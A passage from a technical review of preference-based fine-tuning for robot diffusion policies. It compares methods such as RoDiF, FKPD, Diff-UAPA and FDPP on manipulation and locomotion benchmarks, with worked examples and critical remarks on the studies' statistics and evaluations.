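- **Pushing:** push two blocks to matching targets, with the red block going to the red target.
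- **Sorting:** put a red and a blue block into matching boxes, red first.
- **Aligning:** push a hollow box into position from the inside.
- **Stacking:** build a tower of three blocks in the order red, blue, green.

For the avoiding task, the researchers paired each of 20 preferred trajectories with each of 20 rejected ones, which gave 400 pairs. In every task, they then permanently reversed a random share of the labels. In the table, "mode" is the percentage of attempts in the preferred mode.

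| Task | Pretrained: success / mode | No flipped labels: success / mode | 30% flipped: success / mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding | 78 / 20 | 88 / 88 | 84 / 84 |
| Pushing | 58 / 20 | 53 / 68 | 54 / 66 |
| Sorting | 82 / 23 | 84 / 38 | 84 / 33 |
| Aligning | 5 / 82 | 12 / 90 | 8 / 86 |
| Stacking | 23 / 26 | 29 / 52 | 27 / 41 |

The avoiding task went best. After training, the success rate equals the share of leftward attempts, so every successful attempt seems to have passed on the left. Pushing also changed a lot. Sorting improved much less, reaching only 38% even with clean labels. The robust loss probably did not cause this smaller improvement, because the plain loss from the same paper did about as well without flipped labels. The plain loss fell behind as the share of flipped labels grew.

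The paper describes success rates as slightly higher after training, but on pushing they were lower at every noise level. We can conclude little about success from the aligning and stacking results because each evaluation used only 20 attempts, so a 5% success rate on aligning is a single success.

For avoiding and pushing, the researchers also set $\delta$ according to the share of flipped labels, which a developer wouldn't know. For example, they used 0.3 for 20% and 0.4 for 30%. The other three tasks are a fairer test because $\delta$ was 0.45 throughout. A developer who expects fewer than half of the labels to be wrong could start with that value.

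No person labelled these pairs, and the way they were made suits a method based on voting. With 30% of labels flipped, each of the 20 preferred trajectories in the avoiding task still wins about 14 of its 20 comparisons. The chance that it loses more than half is under 2%, so counting wins alone would identify nearly all of the preferred trajectories. People usually label far fewer combinations, and their mistakes aren't random. If a camera angle makes every annotator misjudge the distance to the box in the same way, a majority vote won't correct the error.

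### CPO, IPO and SimPO

Vatsa and colleagues also compared RoDiF with three losses developed for language models. Contrastive preference optimization (CPO) drops the reference policy and adds imitation of the preferred option. Identity preference optimization (IPO) keeps the reference but replaces $-\log g$ with a squared error that is lowest when the gap between the two log-ratios equals a fixed target. This discourages the policy from widening the gap beyond that target. SimPO drops the reference, averages log-probabilities over the answer's length, and requires the preferred answer to score higher than the other by a margin.

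The figures below are for the avoiding task with none, 20% and 30% of the labels flipped.

| Loss | Success (%) | Preferred mode (%) |
|---|---|---|
| RoDiF | 88, 86, 84 | 88, 86, 84 |
| CPO | 76, 77, 78 | 69, 70, 71 |
| IPO | 65, 49, 69 | 63, 47, 58 |
| SimPO | 43, 10, 27 | 43, 9, 21 |

Flipping the labels hardly affected CPO. Vatsa and colleagues say CPO fails to steer the policy effectively, probably because of its imitation term, but it still raised the share of leftward passes from 20% to about 70%. CPO was also the steadiest of the three alternatives, which suggests that imitation helps with bad labels as well as runaway errors.

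The paper presents SimPO's collapse as confirmation that hard margins overfit to wrong labels. However, SimPO had already reduced success from 78% to 43% with clean labels, so the loss or its settings were unsuitable before any noise was added. Both SimPO and IPO also did better with 30% of labels flipped than with 20%, which more noise can't explain. Differences between training runs probably account for part of these results. The paper cites other direct losses designed for noisy labels but doesn't include them in the comparison.

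### Training across groups of users

RoDiF treats disagreement between annotators as label corruption. If 30% of users want the arm to pass on the right, RoDiF counts their labels as errors and tries to learn the majority's preference. In *Uncertainty-Aware Preference Alignment for Diffusion Policies*, Miao, Xu and colleagues (2025) instead assume that preferences come from people with different backgrounds. Their method, Diff-UAPA, trains one diffusion policy in rounds, adapting it to the preferences of one user group after another. It uses regret-based preferences and needs no reward function.

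Training in rounds risks letting the latest group override the earlier ones. The method counters this with a maximum a posteriori objective, which combines the likelihood of the new labels with a prior belief about how good each behaviour is. The prior is a Beta distribution, a distribution over probabilities whose two parameters can represent counts of votes for and against.

Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *A Distributional Approach to Uncertainty-Aware Preference Alignment Using Offline Demonstrations*, explain this kind of prior in detail for an earlier method, which learns a reward. They fix the scale so that an average trajectory has a score of zero. A trajectory with score $u$ then beats the average one with probability $g(u)$. If the prior on this probability is a Beta distribution with parameters $m$ and $n$, and the trajectory wins $w$ and loses $l$ comparisons with average opponents,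 the best estimate of its score is

$$u=\log\frac{w+m}{l+n}$$

Suppose one clip wins both of its two comparisons and another wins 18 of 20. Without a prior, the first clip gets an infinite score and the second gets $\ln(18/2)\approx2.20$. A prior with $m=n=2$ adds two wins and two losses to each clip, so the scores become $\ln(4/2)\approx0.69$ and $\ln(20/4)\approx1.61$, and the clip with more evidence ranks higher. In Xu and colleagues' method, a neural network learns the prior from the dataset, so that trajectories with more comparisons get a narrower distribution. They then train a policy that avoids behaviour with uncertain rewards.

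For direct training, such a prior adds a penalty to the preference loss:

$$-\log g(u^+-u^-)-\sum_{u\in\{u^+,\,u^-\}}\left[m\log g(u)+n\log g(-u)\right]$$

With $m=n=\frac12$, this is exactly Wu and colleagues' loss, which includes a proximal term to keep scores near the reference. A prior learned from earlier groups could differ between segments, and would pull each score towards those groups' opinion of that segment.

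Miao and colleagues tested Diff-UAPA in simulation and on real robots with several configurations of human preferences. They report that it aligned the policies reliably and reduced the influence of inconsistent preferences between groups. Luu and colleagues later adopted their practice of starting from a policy that succeeds about 40% of the time.

A Beta distribution can represent a lack of evidence but not a divided population. If 50 people vote for the left route and 50 for the right, the distribution becomes narrow around 0.5, as it would if all 100 were indifferent and answered at random. In both cases the method would treat the two routes as equally good, with more certainty as votes accumulate, although in the first case every user cares which route the arm takes.

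### What one policy does with a split vote

Suppose 70% of the labels favour left, the rest favour right, and the pretrained policy takes each route equally often. The reference-based loss is lowest when the odds of going left are $(0.7/0.3)^{1/\beta}$. With $\beta=0.5$, the arm goes left 84% of the time. With $\beta=0.1$, the value that Vatsa and colleagues used for the avoiding task, it goes left more than 99.9% of the time. Developers usually choose $\beta$ to keep training stable, but when labels conflict, it also determines how often the arm takes the route that fewer labels favour.

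The loss gives every label equal weight, so a group that answers ten times as many questions has ten times the influence. Giving each person's labels the same total weight removes this effect.

Pooling can work well if there is a compromise. Suppose the arm can also lift the cup over the box. One group gives left a score of 2, right −2 and over 1, and an equally large group reverses the scores for left and right. Each group likes going over slightly less than its own side but much more than the other side. In the pooled labels, going over beats each side 61% of the time. With $\beta=0.5$ and a pretrained policy that uses all three routes equally often, the trained arm goes over the box in 55% of attempts. This requires comparisons that include clips of the arm going over the box.

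### Conditioning on the user

If there is no good compromise between users' preferences, the policy can instead take an extra input $c$ that identifies the user, becoming $\pi_\theta(a\mid s,c)$. The preference loss stays the same, but each pair trains the policy with $c$ set to the person who labelled it, so one user's preference for left no longer contradicts another's preference for right.

*Personalized Preference Fine-tuning of Diffusion Models* (2025) adapts image generators to individual users' preferences. It represents each user by a vector, feeds the vector into the network through additional layers and trains with a variant of the Diffusion-DPO loss. A new user supplies only a few ranked examples. Its images won an average of 76% of comparisons against those of earlier models, with GPT-4o as the judge.

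For decision-making, *Latent Embedding Adaptation for Human Preference Alignment in Diffusion Planners* (2025) pretrains a model that generates whole trajectories, using a large dataset without rewards. It then represents a user's preferences by a vector with few dimensions, so that it can adapt to that user with a small set of preferences. (Some policies take a desired attribute, such as speed, as input instead of a user's identity.)

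Developers can also train a separate policy for each user. *Preference Aligned Visuomotor Diffusion Policies* does this in its cloth-folding experiments, adapting a pretrained policy to one person's way of folding. Separate policies keep one user's preferences from affecting another user's policy, but each new user requires more training and testing. *RAG-Diff* (Ye, Ha and colleagues, 2026) avoids retraining by leaving the diffusion policy frozen and guiding it towards a user's constraints while it runs.

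All of these approaches leave fewer labels per person, which makes errors more serious. If someone answers the same question five times and errs 20% of the time, most of the answers will be wrong in about 6% of cases. With 25 answers, this falls well below 0.1%. Developers can reduce the problem by grouping people who answer similarly and conditioning on the group, although a person with unusual tastes may then be put in the wrong group.

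Conditioning the policy on the user also requires the robot to serve one person at a time. If two people with opposite wishes share the table, the robot can't satisfy both, so the developers need a rule, such as alternating between them or favoring whoever sits closer.

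## Checking the result on benchmarks and real robots

After preference training, developers need to know whether the robot still completes the task, whether it does it the way the user prefers, and how varied its behaviour still is. Most of the studies below measure only task success, and only the one on cloth folding reports figures from real robots.

### What a sound test measures

A policy can follow the preference more often yet succeed less often, so a test should record both for every attempt. Suppose policy A delivers the cup in 90% of attempts and passes on the left, the preferred side, in half of those. Policy B delivers it in 60% and passes on the left in 95% of those. B delivers the cup while passing on the left more often than A (57% of attempts, against 45%), but it also fails to deliver it four times as often.

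Variety is harder to judge because some of the loss is intended. The user wants rightward passes to disappear but may not mind whether the arm keeps high or low on the left, and a policy that can do both has an alternative when something blocks one path. To measure variety, developers can run the policy many times from the same state, sort the attempts by route and compute the effective number of routes:

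$$N_{\text{eff}}=\exp\left(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i\right)$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of attempts that take route $i$. Two routes used equally often give a value of 2, and a 95–5 split gives about 1.2.

Every result also needs two baselines. Testing the pretrained policy under the same conditions shows how much preference training changed performance. Training a copy of the same network to imitate only the preferred behaviour shows whether using the rejected behaviour as well helped.

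Chance affects both the training and the test. Repeating the training with a different random seed produces a different policy, so one run per method isn't enough. Each test attempt also succeeds or fails partly by luck. With 20 attempts, a policy whose true success rate is 70% can easily score anywhere from 50% to 90%. Detecting a rise from 50% to 60% with 80% reliability takes nearly 400 attempts per policy. Starting every policy from the same set of positions removes some of this variation.

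If the aim is to satisfy a particular user, that user should also judge the result. Developers can show them new pairs of clips, one from the pretrained policy and one from the policy trained on their preferences, without revealing which is which.

### FKPD on six manipulation tasks

Shan and colleagues compared FKPD, their method with the forward KL penalty, with supervised fine-tuning, preference-based implicit Q-learning and contrastive preference learning on MetaWorld. Supervised fine-tuning imitates all the segments and then only the preferred ones. Preference-based implicit Q-learning fits a reward model to the labels, then uses RL to optimise a policy on the recorded data. The table gives success rates in per cent on the 20k sparse dataset, with standard errors over three seeds.

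| Task | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference-based implicit Q-learning | Contrastive preference learning | FKPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bin picking | 67.0 ± 4.9 | 75.0 ± 3.3 | **83.2 ± 3.5** | 76.3 ± 1.5 |
| Button pressing | 21.4 ± 2.7 | 19.5 ± 1.8 | 29.8 ± 1.8 | **33.3 ± 4.5** |
| Door opening | 63.6 ± 2.4 | 79.0 ± 6.6 | 77.9 ± 5.0 | **84.3 ± 2.1** |
| Drawer opening | 63.5 ± 0.9 | 76.2 ± 2.8 | 79.1 ± 5.0 | **91.3 ± 2.3** |
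| Plate sliding | 41.9 ± 3.1 | 55.5 ± 4.2 | 56.4 ± 3.9 | **66.3 ± 7.4** |
| Sweeping into a hole | 50.9 ± 3.2 | 73.4 ± 4.2 | **81.2 ± 1.6** | 76.3 ± 2.1 |
| Average | 51.4 | 63.1 | 67.9 | 71.3 |

FKPD did best on four of the six tasks. It also did best on four with the 2.5k dense dataset, where contrastive preference learning led on bin picking (80.0% against 77.0%) and plate sliding (61.1% against 58.3%). Many of the differences are small compared with the noise. Drawer opening is the only task in the table where FKPD's lead over contrastive preference learning is more than twice the lead's standard error. FKPD's lead on button pressing was clearer with the dense dataset, at 34.7% against 24.5%.

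Contrastive preference learning used a Gaussian policy, so the methods in this comparison differ in both the loss and the kind of policy. Shan and colleagues credit the diffusion policy, which can represent more complex behaviour, but the forward KL penalty could also have helped. Training both kinds of policy with each loss would separate the two effects.

FKPD's relative gains in the comparison of penalties imply that the pretrained diffusion policy started at roughly 60% on door opening, 62% on drawer opening and 21% on button pressing, about where supervised fine-tuning ended. So the diffusion policy alone gave no advantage on these tasks, and most of the improvement came during preference training. If the supervised baseline used the same diffusion network, its results would show how much of that improvement imitation could have produced, but it is unclear whether it did.

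### Locomotion scores and the help of a critic

Shan and colleagues also used D4RL, a collection of recorded behaviour for testing offline RL, in which a score of 0 corresponds to a random policy and 100 to an expert. They write that FKPD outperformed contrastive preference learning on five of six locomotion tasks, but their table shows only four:

- With recordings that include expert behaviour, FKPD scored higher on hopping (80.5 against 64.5) and running (94.7 against 90.9), and was practically level on walking (107.8 against 107.9).
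- With recordings from agents that were still learning, it scored higher on walking (69.3 against 48.3) and marginally higher on running (45.5 against 45.3), but lower on hopping (100.7 against 111.2).

Preference-based implicit Q-learning scored higher than FKPD on three of the six tasks, and FKPD had the best score of the four methods only on the two running tasks.

These scores measure the policy combined with a critic, a network that estimates how good an action is. Shan and colleagues trained the critic on the same preferences and used it to discard poor candidate actions before the simulated robot acted. Their settings for these tasks make the FKPD loss close to imitation of the preferred segments, so the critic may account for much of the result.

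The motion planner in *NeurRAFT* also generates several trajectories, checks them against obstacles reconstructed from a depth camera, and executes the best one. This selection makes sense on a robot, but a test of preference training should also include the success rate of the policy's first sample.

Results on other D4RL tasks were mixed. FKPD scored higher than contrastive preference learning on two sets of kitchen recordings (56.0 against 52.5, and 63.5 against 49.4). On two sets in which a simulated hand turns a pen, it scored much lower (53.1 against 76.3, and 56.5 against 75.1). Shan and colleagues took the contrastive preference learning scores for these four sets from another publication, so the test conditions may have differed.

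### Labels computed from progress

Luu and colleagues developed Progress-Guided Preference Generation, which labels a robot's own attempts by comparing them with a few demonstrations. A pretrained vision network called R3M first turns each camera image into a list of numbers, so that a program can measure how similar two images are. For the robot's image $o_t$ and the demonstration's image $\tilde o_j$, the similarity is

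$$P_{t,j}=\exp\left(-\lambda\,d(o_t,\tilde o_j)\right)$$

where $d$ is the distance between the images and $\lambda$ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. The program then calculates how well the attempt has covered the demonstration's first $j$ images in the right order:

$$C_{t,j}=\max\left\{C_{t-1,j},\;C_{t,j-1}P_{t,j}\right\}$$

The progress score at time $t$ is the coverage of everything before the demonstration's final image, multiplied by the similarity to that final image.

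Suppose a demonstration has three images, showing the arm gripping the cup, passing the box and reaching the target. Let the similarity be 0.9 when the robot's image matches and 0.1 when it doesn't. An attempt that matches all three in order scores $0.9\times0.9\times0.9\approx0.73$. An attempt that goes from the grip to the target without passing the box as demonstrated scores $0.9\times0.1\times0.9\approx0.08$.

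A clip's score is the change in progress over the clip. Luu and colleagues describe progress as never falling, but strictly this is true only of the coverage. If the arm reaches the target and then moves away, its similarity to the final image drops, and the lower score usefully penalises the move.

The program compares each clip with several demonstrations and keeps the highest score, so the robot can follow any of them. Keeping the highest score raised success at placing a square nut on a rod to 72.0%, from 52.7% with averaging. But it also limits what the labels can express. If some demonstrations pass the box on the right, rightward passes score as high as leftward ones, so the user at the table would have to supply only leftward demonstrations to teach the robot to prefer the left.

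### Results on five manipulation tasks

Luu and colleagues tested the method on Robomimic, a simulated benchmark whose tasks range from lifting a cube to assembling a frame and hanging a tool on it. For each task, they pretrained a policy to about 40% success and collected 500 of its attempts. They then trained the policy on pairs of clips from these attempts and the demonstrations, and tested it in 50 episodes with each of three seeds.

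They also replaced the progress labels with labels from other models and kept the rest of the procedure the same. Robometer is a large network trained to estimate progress from video, and S3D measures how well a video matches a written description of the task. The table gives success rates in per cent for diffusion policies.

| Task | Pretrained | Progress labels | Robometer labels | S3D labels |
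|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift a cube | 44.0 | 96.7 | 38.7 | 53.3 |
| Move a can | 42.7 | 89.3 | 85.3 | 60.0 |
| Place a square nut | 39.3 | 72.0 | 40.0 | 62.8 |
| Hand over a hammer with two arms | about 40 | 58.7 | 28.0 | 26.7 |
| Assemble a frame and hang a tool | about 40 | 56.0 | 31.3 | 54.0 |

Success rose on every task with progress labels. Training with the same loss on the other labels sometimes made the policy worse, so a poor label source can cancel the benefit of preference training. Success also depended on the vision network, falling from 72.0% to 42.7% on the nut task when a general-purpose image and language model replaced R3M.

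Imitating the demonstrations and all the attempts brought little improvement. Imitating only the successful attempts also gave a lower average than preference training, even though it used the simulator's record of which attempts had succeeded. Labels based on the benchmark's true reward generally worked about as well as progress labels when that reward was detailed. They worked less well on the two hardest tasks, where the reward was nearly the same for many different clips.

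Demonstrations were useful as training data as well as for labelling. When Luu and colleagues left them out of the training data but still used them for labelling, success on moving a can rose from 42.7% to 64.7%, well below the 89.3% in the table. Success on lifting a cube fell from 44.0% to 32.7%. Adding back only 40 demonstrations raised success on the two tasks to 88.0% and 95.3%. Comparisons among the robot's own attempts can help, but they did not reliably replace demonstrations.

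The method also relies on the task moving steadily towards its goal. Luu and colleagues note that it may misjudge tasks in which the robot has to undo something before continuing.

### One policy for ten household tasks

Their experiment with GR00T N1.7 used LIBERO-10, a simulated benchmark of ten two-part tasks, such as putting a mug in a microwave and closing the door. A single policy learned all ten from written instructions. As reported earlier, preference training raised average success from 50.5% to 72.1%. That was 7.3 ± 3.6 percentage points higher than imitation over three seeds, with 50 attempts per task and seed.

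Results varied widely by task. Preference training raised success at putting soup and tomato sauce in a basket from 18.0% to 64.7%, while imitation reached 37.3%. Preference training did best on seven tasks, but imitation did better on two others, most clearly on putting a book in a holder (72.7% against 58.7%).

Neither imitation nor preference training taught the policy to put two coffee pots on a stove. The pretrained policy succeeded in 3.3% of attempts. Its success rate stayed the same after imitation and fell to 1.3%, or two successes in 150 attempts, after preference training. None of the 20 attempts collected for training had succeeded, and five demonstrations evidently weren't enough to make up for this. Developers should therefore check that the policy sometimes succeeds at a task before expecting comparisons to improve its performance.

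### Keeping a four-legged robot upright

In *Preference Aligned Diffusion Planner for Quadrupedal Locomotion Control*, Yuan, Shang and colleagues (2024) applied the FKPD loss to a four-legged robot with 12 joints. They first trained a diffusion policy to imitate recordings of three gaits from an existing RL controller. In simulation, the robot often fell when it reached states that the recordings didn't cover. The researchers then collected the policy's own simulated attempts and automatically labelled pairs of clips.

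For each state and action in a clip, a program finds the nearest state and action in the best expert trajectory. If the distance between them is $d_t$, that step scores $\exp(-0.5\,d_t/12)$, and the program labels the clip with the higher total as preferred. This scoring rewards a clip for starting in a regular gait, even if the policy did nothing to get there. For comparison, the researchers also made labels from the controller's original reward.

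An attempt counts as stable if the robot doesn't fall within 250 steps. Each figure comes from 1,024 attempts for each of three seeds.

| Gait and target speed | Stable before (%) | Stable with distance labels (%) | Stable with reward labels (%) | Speed before and with distance labels (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pacing, 0.5 m/s | 72.0 | 81.6 | 87.3 | 0.43, 0.46 |
| Trotting, 0.5 m/s | 58.7 | 78.5 | 85.2 | 0.36, 0.42 |
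| Bounding, 0.5 m/s | 60.1 | 70.8 | 72.4 | 0.21, 0.44 |
| Pacing, 1.0 m/s | 81.4 | 91.6 | 91.8 | 0.62, 0.64 |
| Trotting, 1.0 m/s | 66.6 | 84.4 | 89.5 | 0.61, 0.63 |
| Bounding, 1.0 m/s | 46.6 | 84.3 | 89.2 | 0.78, 0.72 |

Stability improved in all six settings, and each figure comes from at least 3,000 attempts. But the robot still moved far too slowly when the target was 1.0 m/s. When bounding at that target, it fell much less often after training with distance labels but also moved further below the target speed, which counting falls alone would not have shown.

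With reward labels from 1,024 episodes, pacing at 0.5 m/s was stable in 69.5% of attempts, slightly less than before training. With labels from 3,072 episodes, it was stable in 87.3%. Training failed in all six settings without continued imitation.

Yuan and colleagues did not include a policy that simply imitated the better new clips, so it is unclear how much the pairwise comparisons contributed. They also ran the trained policy on a real Unitree Go1 robot and report that it worked on both rough cement and a smooth plastic floor, but they give no fall rates and do not compare it with the pretrained policy.

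### Choosing how to grasp

Grasping is a simpler setting because the model generates one hand pose instead of a sequence of actions. In *EvolvingGrasp*, Zhu, Zhong and colleagues (2025) trained a diffusion model that takes an object's shape and generates poses for a robot hand with 24 joint angles. They then compressed it into a faster model that needs only a few denoising steps.

For the main results, a simulator labeled each grasp by pushing the object in six directions. The grasp counted as successful if the object never moved more than 2 cm. The loss compares all the successful poses for an object with all the failed ones, so the two groups don't have to be the same size.

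The improvements were small. With eight denoising steps, success rose on all four datasets: from 65.2% to 65.4%, from 75.6% to 80.3%, from 63.6% to 64.4%, and from 56.8% to 60.8%. With two or four steps, the changes ranged from a loss of 1.0 percentage point to a gain of 2.1.

The model had most of its advantage over earlier systems before preference training. On the dataset where preference training added 0.2 points, the model reached 65.2% without it, compared with 53.6% for the best earlier system. The model's training and sampling include physical constraints that keep the fingers on the object's surface and out of its interior.

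Zhu and colleagues ran the preference training on the test portion of each dataset, so the results show how well the model adapts to objects it has received feedback on, not whether the improvement carries over to new ones. The choice of settings also changed the results by about as much as the largest gain. On the dataset where success reached 80.3%, other values of $\beta$ gave between 76.8% and 79.4%.

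A person can also select the preferred poses. In one example, early grasps of a camera covered its lens, and after several rounds of feedback the model produced grasps that left the lens clear. This is closer to learning a personal preference, but Zhu and colleagues show it in pictures without measuring how often it worked. They acknowledge that preference training may make the grasps less varied, but they don't measure that either. They also report no success rates for the experiment on a real hand.

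### Folding clothes on real robots

*Preference Aligned Visuomotor Diffusion Policies for Deformable Object Manipulation* most directly tests whether a policy can be trained toward a preferred way of doing a task. Two small robot arms folded trousers, a T-shirt and a sleeved garment, each in three styles. In each setting, human demonstrations of one style served as preferred examples and demonstrations of another as rejected ones. The reference policy had learned the remaining style from 100 demonstrations. The styles then swapped roles, giving three settings per garment and nine in total.

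Each policy trained on 60 preferred demonstrations, and the preference methods also used 60 rejected ones. The robot earned up to 1 point in total for picking up and placing the cloth at the positions the preferred style requires. The score therefore combines success at folding with adherence to the preferred style, and it gives partial credit for incomplete folds. The table shows averages over the three styles.

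| Training | Trousers | Sleeves | T-shirt | All nine settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of preferred demonstrations | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| Pairwise loss | 0.68 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Pairwise loss, weighted by image similarity | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.61 |
| Separate score for each demonstration | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| Separate scores, weighted by image similarity | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.69 |

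The plain pairwise loss was no better than imitation on average, although the paper describes preference training as consistently better. This was even though the comparison favored preference training, whose policies started from one that could already fold the same garment in another style, while the imitation policies started from one trained on a separate folding task. The researchers report that this initial training gave imitation no significant boost, but starting both from the same policy would have made the comparison fairer.

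The study includes 1,170 attempts, but the researchers trained only one policy per method in each setting, so the results don't show how much performance would vary between training runs. In a separate experiment on one style each for trousers and sleeves, they varied the number of preferred demonstrations from 20 to 95. Counting a score of at least 0.75 as success, they estimated an 87% probability that the best preference method was better than imitation on trousers and 70% on sleeves. But with only 20 preferred demonstrations of folding trousers, that method did worse than all the others, and the robot often ended up in positions that its training data hadn't covered.

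## Choosing between direct training, reward learning and imitation

Besides training a policy directly on preference labels, developers can imitate the preferred behaviour and discard the rest, or fit a reward network to the labels and then improve the policy by RL. Under ideal conditions, reward learning followed by RL produces the same policy as direct training. Those conditions rarely hold for robots, so the choice depends on which of them fail.

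### When both methods find the same policy

*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) proves that direct training and reward learning have the same optimum if labels are unlimited, people's answers follow the Bradley–Terry model, the reward network can represent the true reward, and the policy network can represent the best policy. The proof also uses exact probabilities, which the denoising error only approximates.

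Suppose the policy network can't represent the best policy because its camera doesn't show whether the cup is full, although the annotators and the reward network have that information. The cup is full in a quarter of attempts. When it is full, passing on the left is better by 8 points because the right-hand route tends to spill it. When it is empty, passing on the right is better by 2 points. The policy has to choose left with the same probability in both cases.

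RL averages the rewards. The average advantage of going left is $0.25\times8-0.75\times2=0.5$, so with $\beta=1$ and a reference policy that uses both routes equally, the arm goes left 62% of the time. Direct training averages people's choices instead. Nearly everyone picks left for a full cup and 12% pick it for an empty one, so left wins 34% of comparisons and the arm goes left at the same rate. With a full cup, a 4-point advantage would already lead 98% of people to pick left, so the rest of the 8-point advantage barely changes the labels.

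Shi and colleagues prove that when only the policy network is too limited to represent the best policy, reward learning plus RL never ends with a worse policy than direct training. Direct training may still do worse even if it collects new pairs from the current policy. If only the reward network is too limited to represent the true reward, direct training has the advantage. For example, a reward network that scores one still image at a time can't represent a preference for slow movement, so RL can't learn it. When both networks are too limited, either method can produce the better policy.

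Reward learning can be the better choice when labels are limited, because a reward is often simpler than the policy that maximises it. For example, "keep left of the box" is a short rule, but the policy has to turn it into the right movement in every state, including early ones where the rule has no visible effect yet. Shi and colleagues construct a task in which the reward depends on only $k$ of $d$ features. With $n$ labels, the error of a reward model that exploits this sparsity can shrink in proportion to $k\log d/n$, while the error of direct training shrinks no faster than $d/n$. For $d=1{,}000$ and $k=10$, the numerators are about 69 and 1,000, ignoring constant factors.

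The task is artificial, with answers only two words long. But in another experiment, which trained a small language model on 1,000 to 9,000 labels, a separate reward model also beat the reward implied by direct training as labels became scarcer. These results cover how well each method learns the reward, but not the resources needed for the RL that follows, which matter more on a robot.

### What the recorded pairs leave open

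Direct training also depends heavily on which actions the data cover. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) shows that even if direct training learns scores that are accurate on average over the reference policy's actions, this guarantees nothing about the trained policy.

For example, suppose the reference policy passes the box on the left or the right but never hits it. After training with $\beta=0.5$, the score $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ is 0.05 too low for both routes. Each route then has only $e^{-0.1}\approx0.90$ of the probability it should have, and the missing 10% goes to actions outside the data, such as driving into the box. The preference loss doesn't change, because both scores are off by the same amount. With $\beta=0.1$, the same error would move 39% of the probability to actions outside the data.

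To rule this out, the reference has to give enough probability to every action that any policy might take. RL needs less, because it samples actions from the policy as it changes and penalises those the reference finds unlikely. Song and colleagues show that if the learned rewards lie between $-R$ and $R$, the final policy satisfies

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\le\frac{2R}{\beta}$$

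A policy identical to the reference has zero penalty, and no change to it can raise the expected reward by more than $2R$, so the best policy's penalty is at most $2R$. Giving positive probability to an action that has zero probability under the reference would make the divergence infinite, so the best policy never takes such an action.

This protection is weaker for actions that are merely rare. Suppose the reference hits the box once in 1,000 attempts, and the reward network wrongly gives collisions a reward of 1 and both safe routes −1. With $\beta=0.5$, the best policy for this reward hits the box in 5% of attempts. With $\beta=0.1$, it does so almost every time. RL can therefore strongly exploit a mistake in the reward network, but fresh attempts also reveal the problem and let people correct the labels.

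Song and colleagues combine the two approaches by training on recorded pairs with the direct loss and computing a reverse KL penalty on fresh, unlabelled samples. On a text-summarisation task with a 2.8-billion-parameter language model, this raised the share of comparisons won from 44% to 51% and reduced the divergence from the reference from 69 to 49. A robot version would be fairly easy to run, because the policy can generate new action chunks for recorded states without moving the arm. The penalty would keep those chunks close to the reference, but it wouldn't show what would happen if the arm executed them.

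### Reward learning plus RL, step by step

Chen and colleagues apply the two-stage method to diffusion policies in FDPP:

1. The pretrained policy runs in simulation, and an annotator compares 1,024 random pairs of states from its attempts.
2. A reward network learns to predict the answers through the Bradley–Terry model.
3. The policy runs again, and each action chunk earns the total reward of the states it leads to.
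4. RL makes the denoising steps behind high-scoring chunks more likely.
5. A KL penalty holds each denoising step close to the pretrained policy's.

The fourth step avoids the missing probability as the recorded-chain losses do, by using the denoising chain that the policy has just produced. Without the penalty, the gradient is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(s,a^0)\sum_{k=1}^{K}\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(a^{k-1}\mid a^k,s)\right]$$

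A reward of 2 thus weights a chunk's denoising steps twice as heavily as a reward of 1. The penalty for one denoising step is the squared distance between the centres that the two policies predict for it, divided by $2\sigma_k^2$. The sum of these penalties over the chain is an upper bound on the reverse KL for the finished chunk.

FDPP updates the policy with PPO (proximal policy optimization). PPO divides each step's probability under the new policy by its probability under the policy that collected the data. Its training objective gives no further gain for changes that push this ratio outside a narrow range around 1, which limits how far one batch of attempts can move the policy.

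DPPO, the method from *Diffusion Policy Policy Optimization*, also applies PPO to denoising steps, but it treats them as part of the robot's full sequence of decisions. It can therefore credit earlier chunks for later success. In FDPP's formulation, each chunk ends its own short episode, so a chunk that lifts the cup early to clear the box later gets no credit for that success.

Fresh attempts during training can give a policy practice that recorded pairs can't. *REFINE-DP* (2026) uses DPPO on a humanoid robot's motion planner, whose small execution errors accumulated until the task sometimes failed. The simulator varies its physical conditions during training, so the planner practises recovering from situations that the original recordings don't contain.

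### What FDPP achieved

Chen and colleagues tested three preferences in simulation. On Push-T, the robot had to keep out of a forbidden area at the bottom right of the workspace. In the other two tests, it had to stack one block on another, with their centres close together in one test and their sides aligned in the other.

| Preference | Before | After | Success before (%) | Success after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
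| Avoid the forbidden area | 0% of attempts comply | 100% comply | 98 | 90 |
| Centre the blocks | 3.9 cm apart | 0.9 cm apart | 88 | 92 |
| Align the blocks | 33° misaligned | 21° misaligned | 88 | 96 |

(The paper describes the Push-T figures as the share of attempts that enter the area, which would mean the training had the opposite of its intended effect. Its pictures show the trained policy avoiding the area.)

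The preference changed behaviour in all three cases, but success fell only on Push-T, where the robot had to take a detour and attempts lengthened from 58 to 120 steps. On the stacking tasks, the preference also made the stack more stable, which helped with the original goal.

On Push-T, a large weight on the KL penalty left the policy almost unchanged, while with a small weight the policy satisfied the reward but lost the ability to push the block. The learned reward contained no information about the original task, so only the penalty preserved that skill. The reward network also gave values near zero to places the pretrained policy had never visited. If every familiar place scores below zero, RL will steer the policy towards unfamiliar ones, even though nobody has judged them.

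These experiments show that the method can work, but they don't compare it with direct training or imitation. Luu and colleagues compared DPPO with their direct method on five manipulation tasks, giving each method about 500 new attempts per task, and DPPO did clearly worse. But this result provides little evidence about learned rewards, because DPPO received the simulator's own success signal. It mainly shows that RL makes slow progress with so few attempts when the only feedback is success or failure.

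### Imitating the best attempts

The simplest alternative to direct training is filtered imitation, in which the robot attempts the task and ordinary training continues on the attempts people prefer. It needs no reference policy, reward network or likelihood, and it can't fail by raising the error on rejected behaviour.

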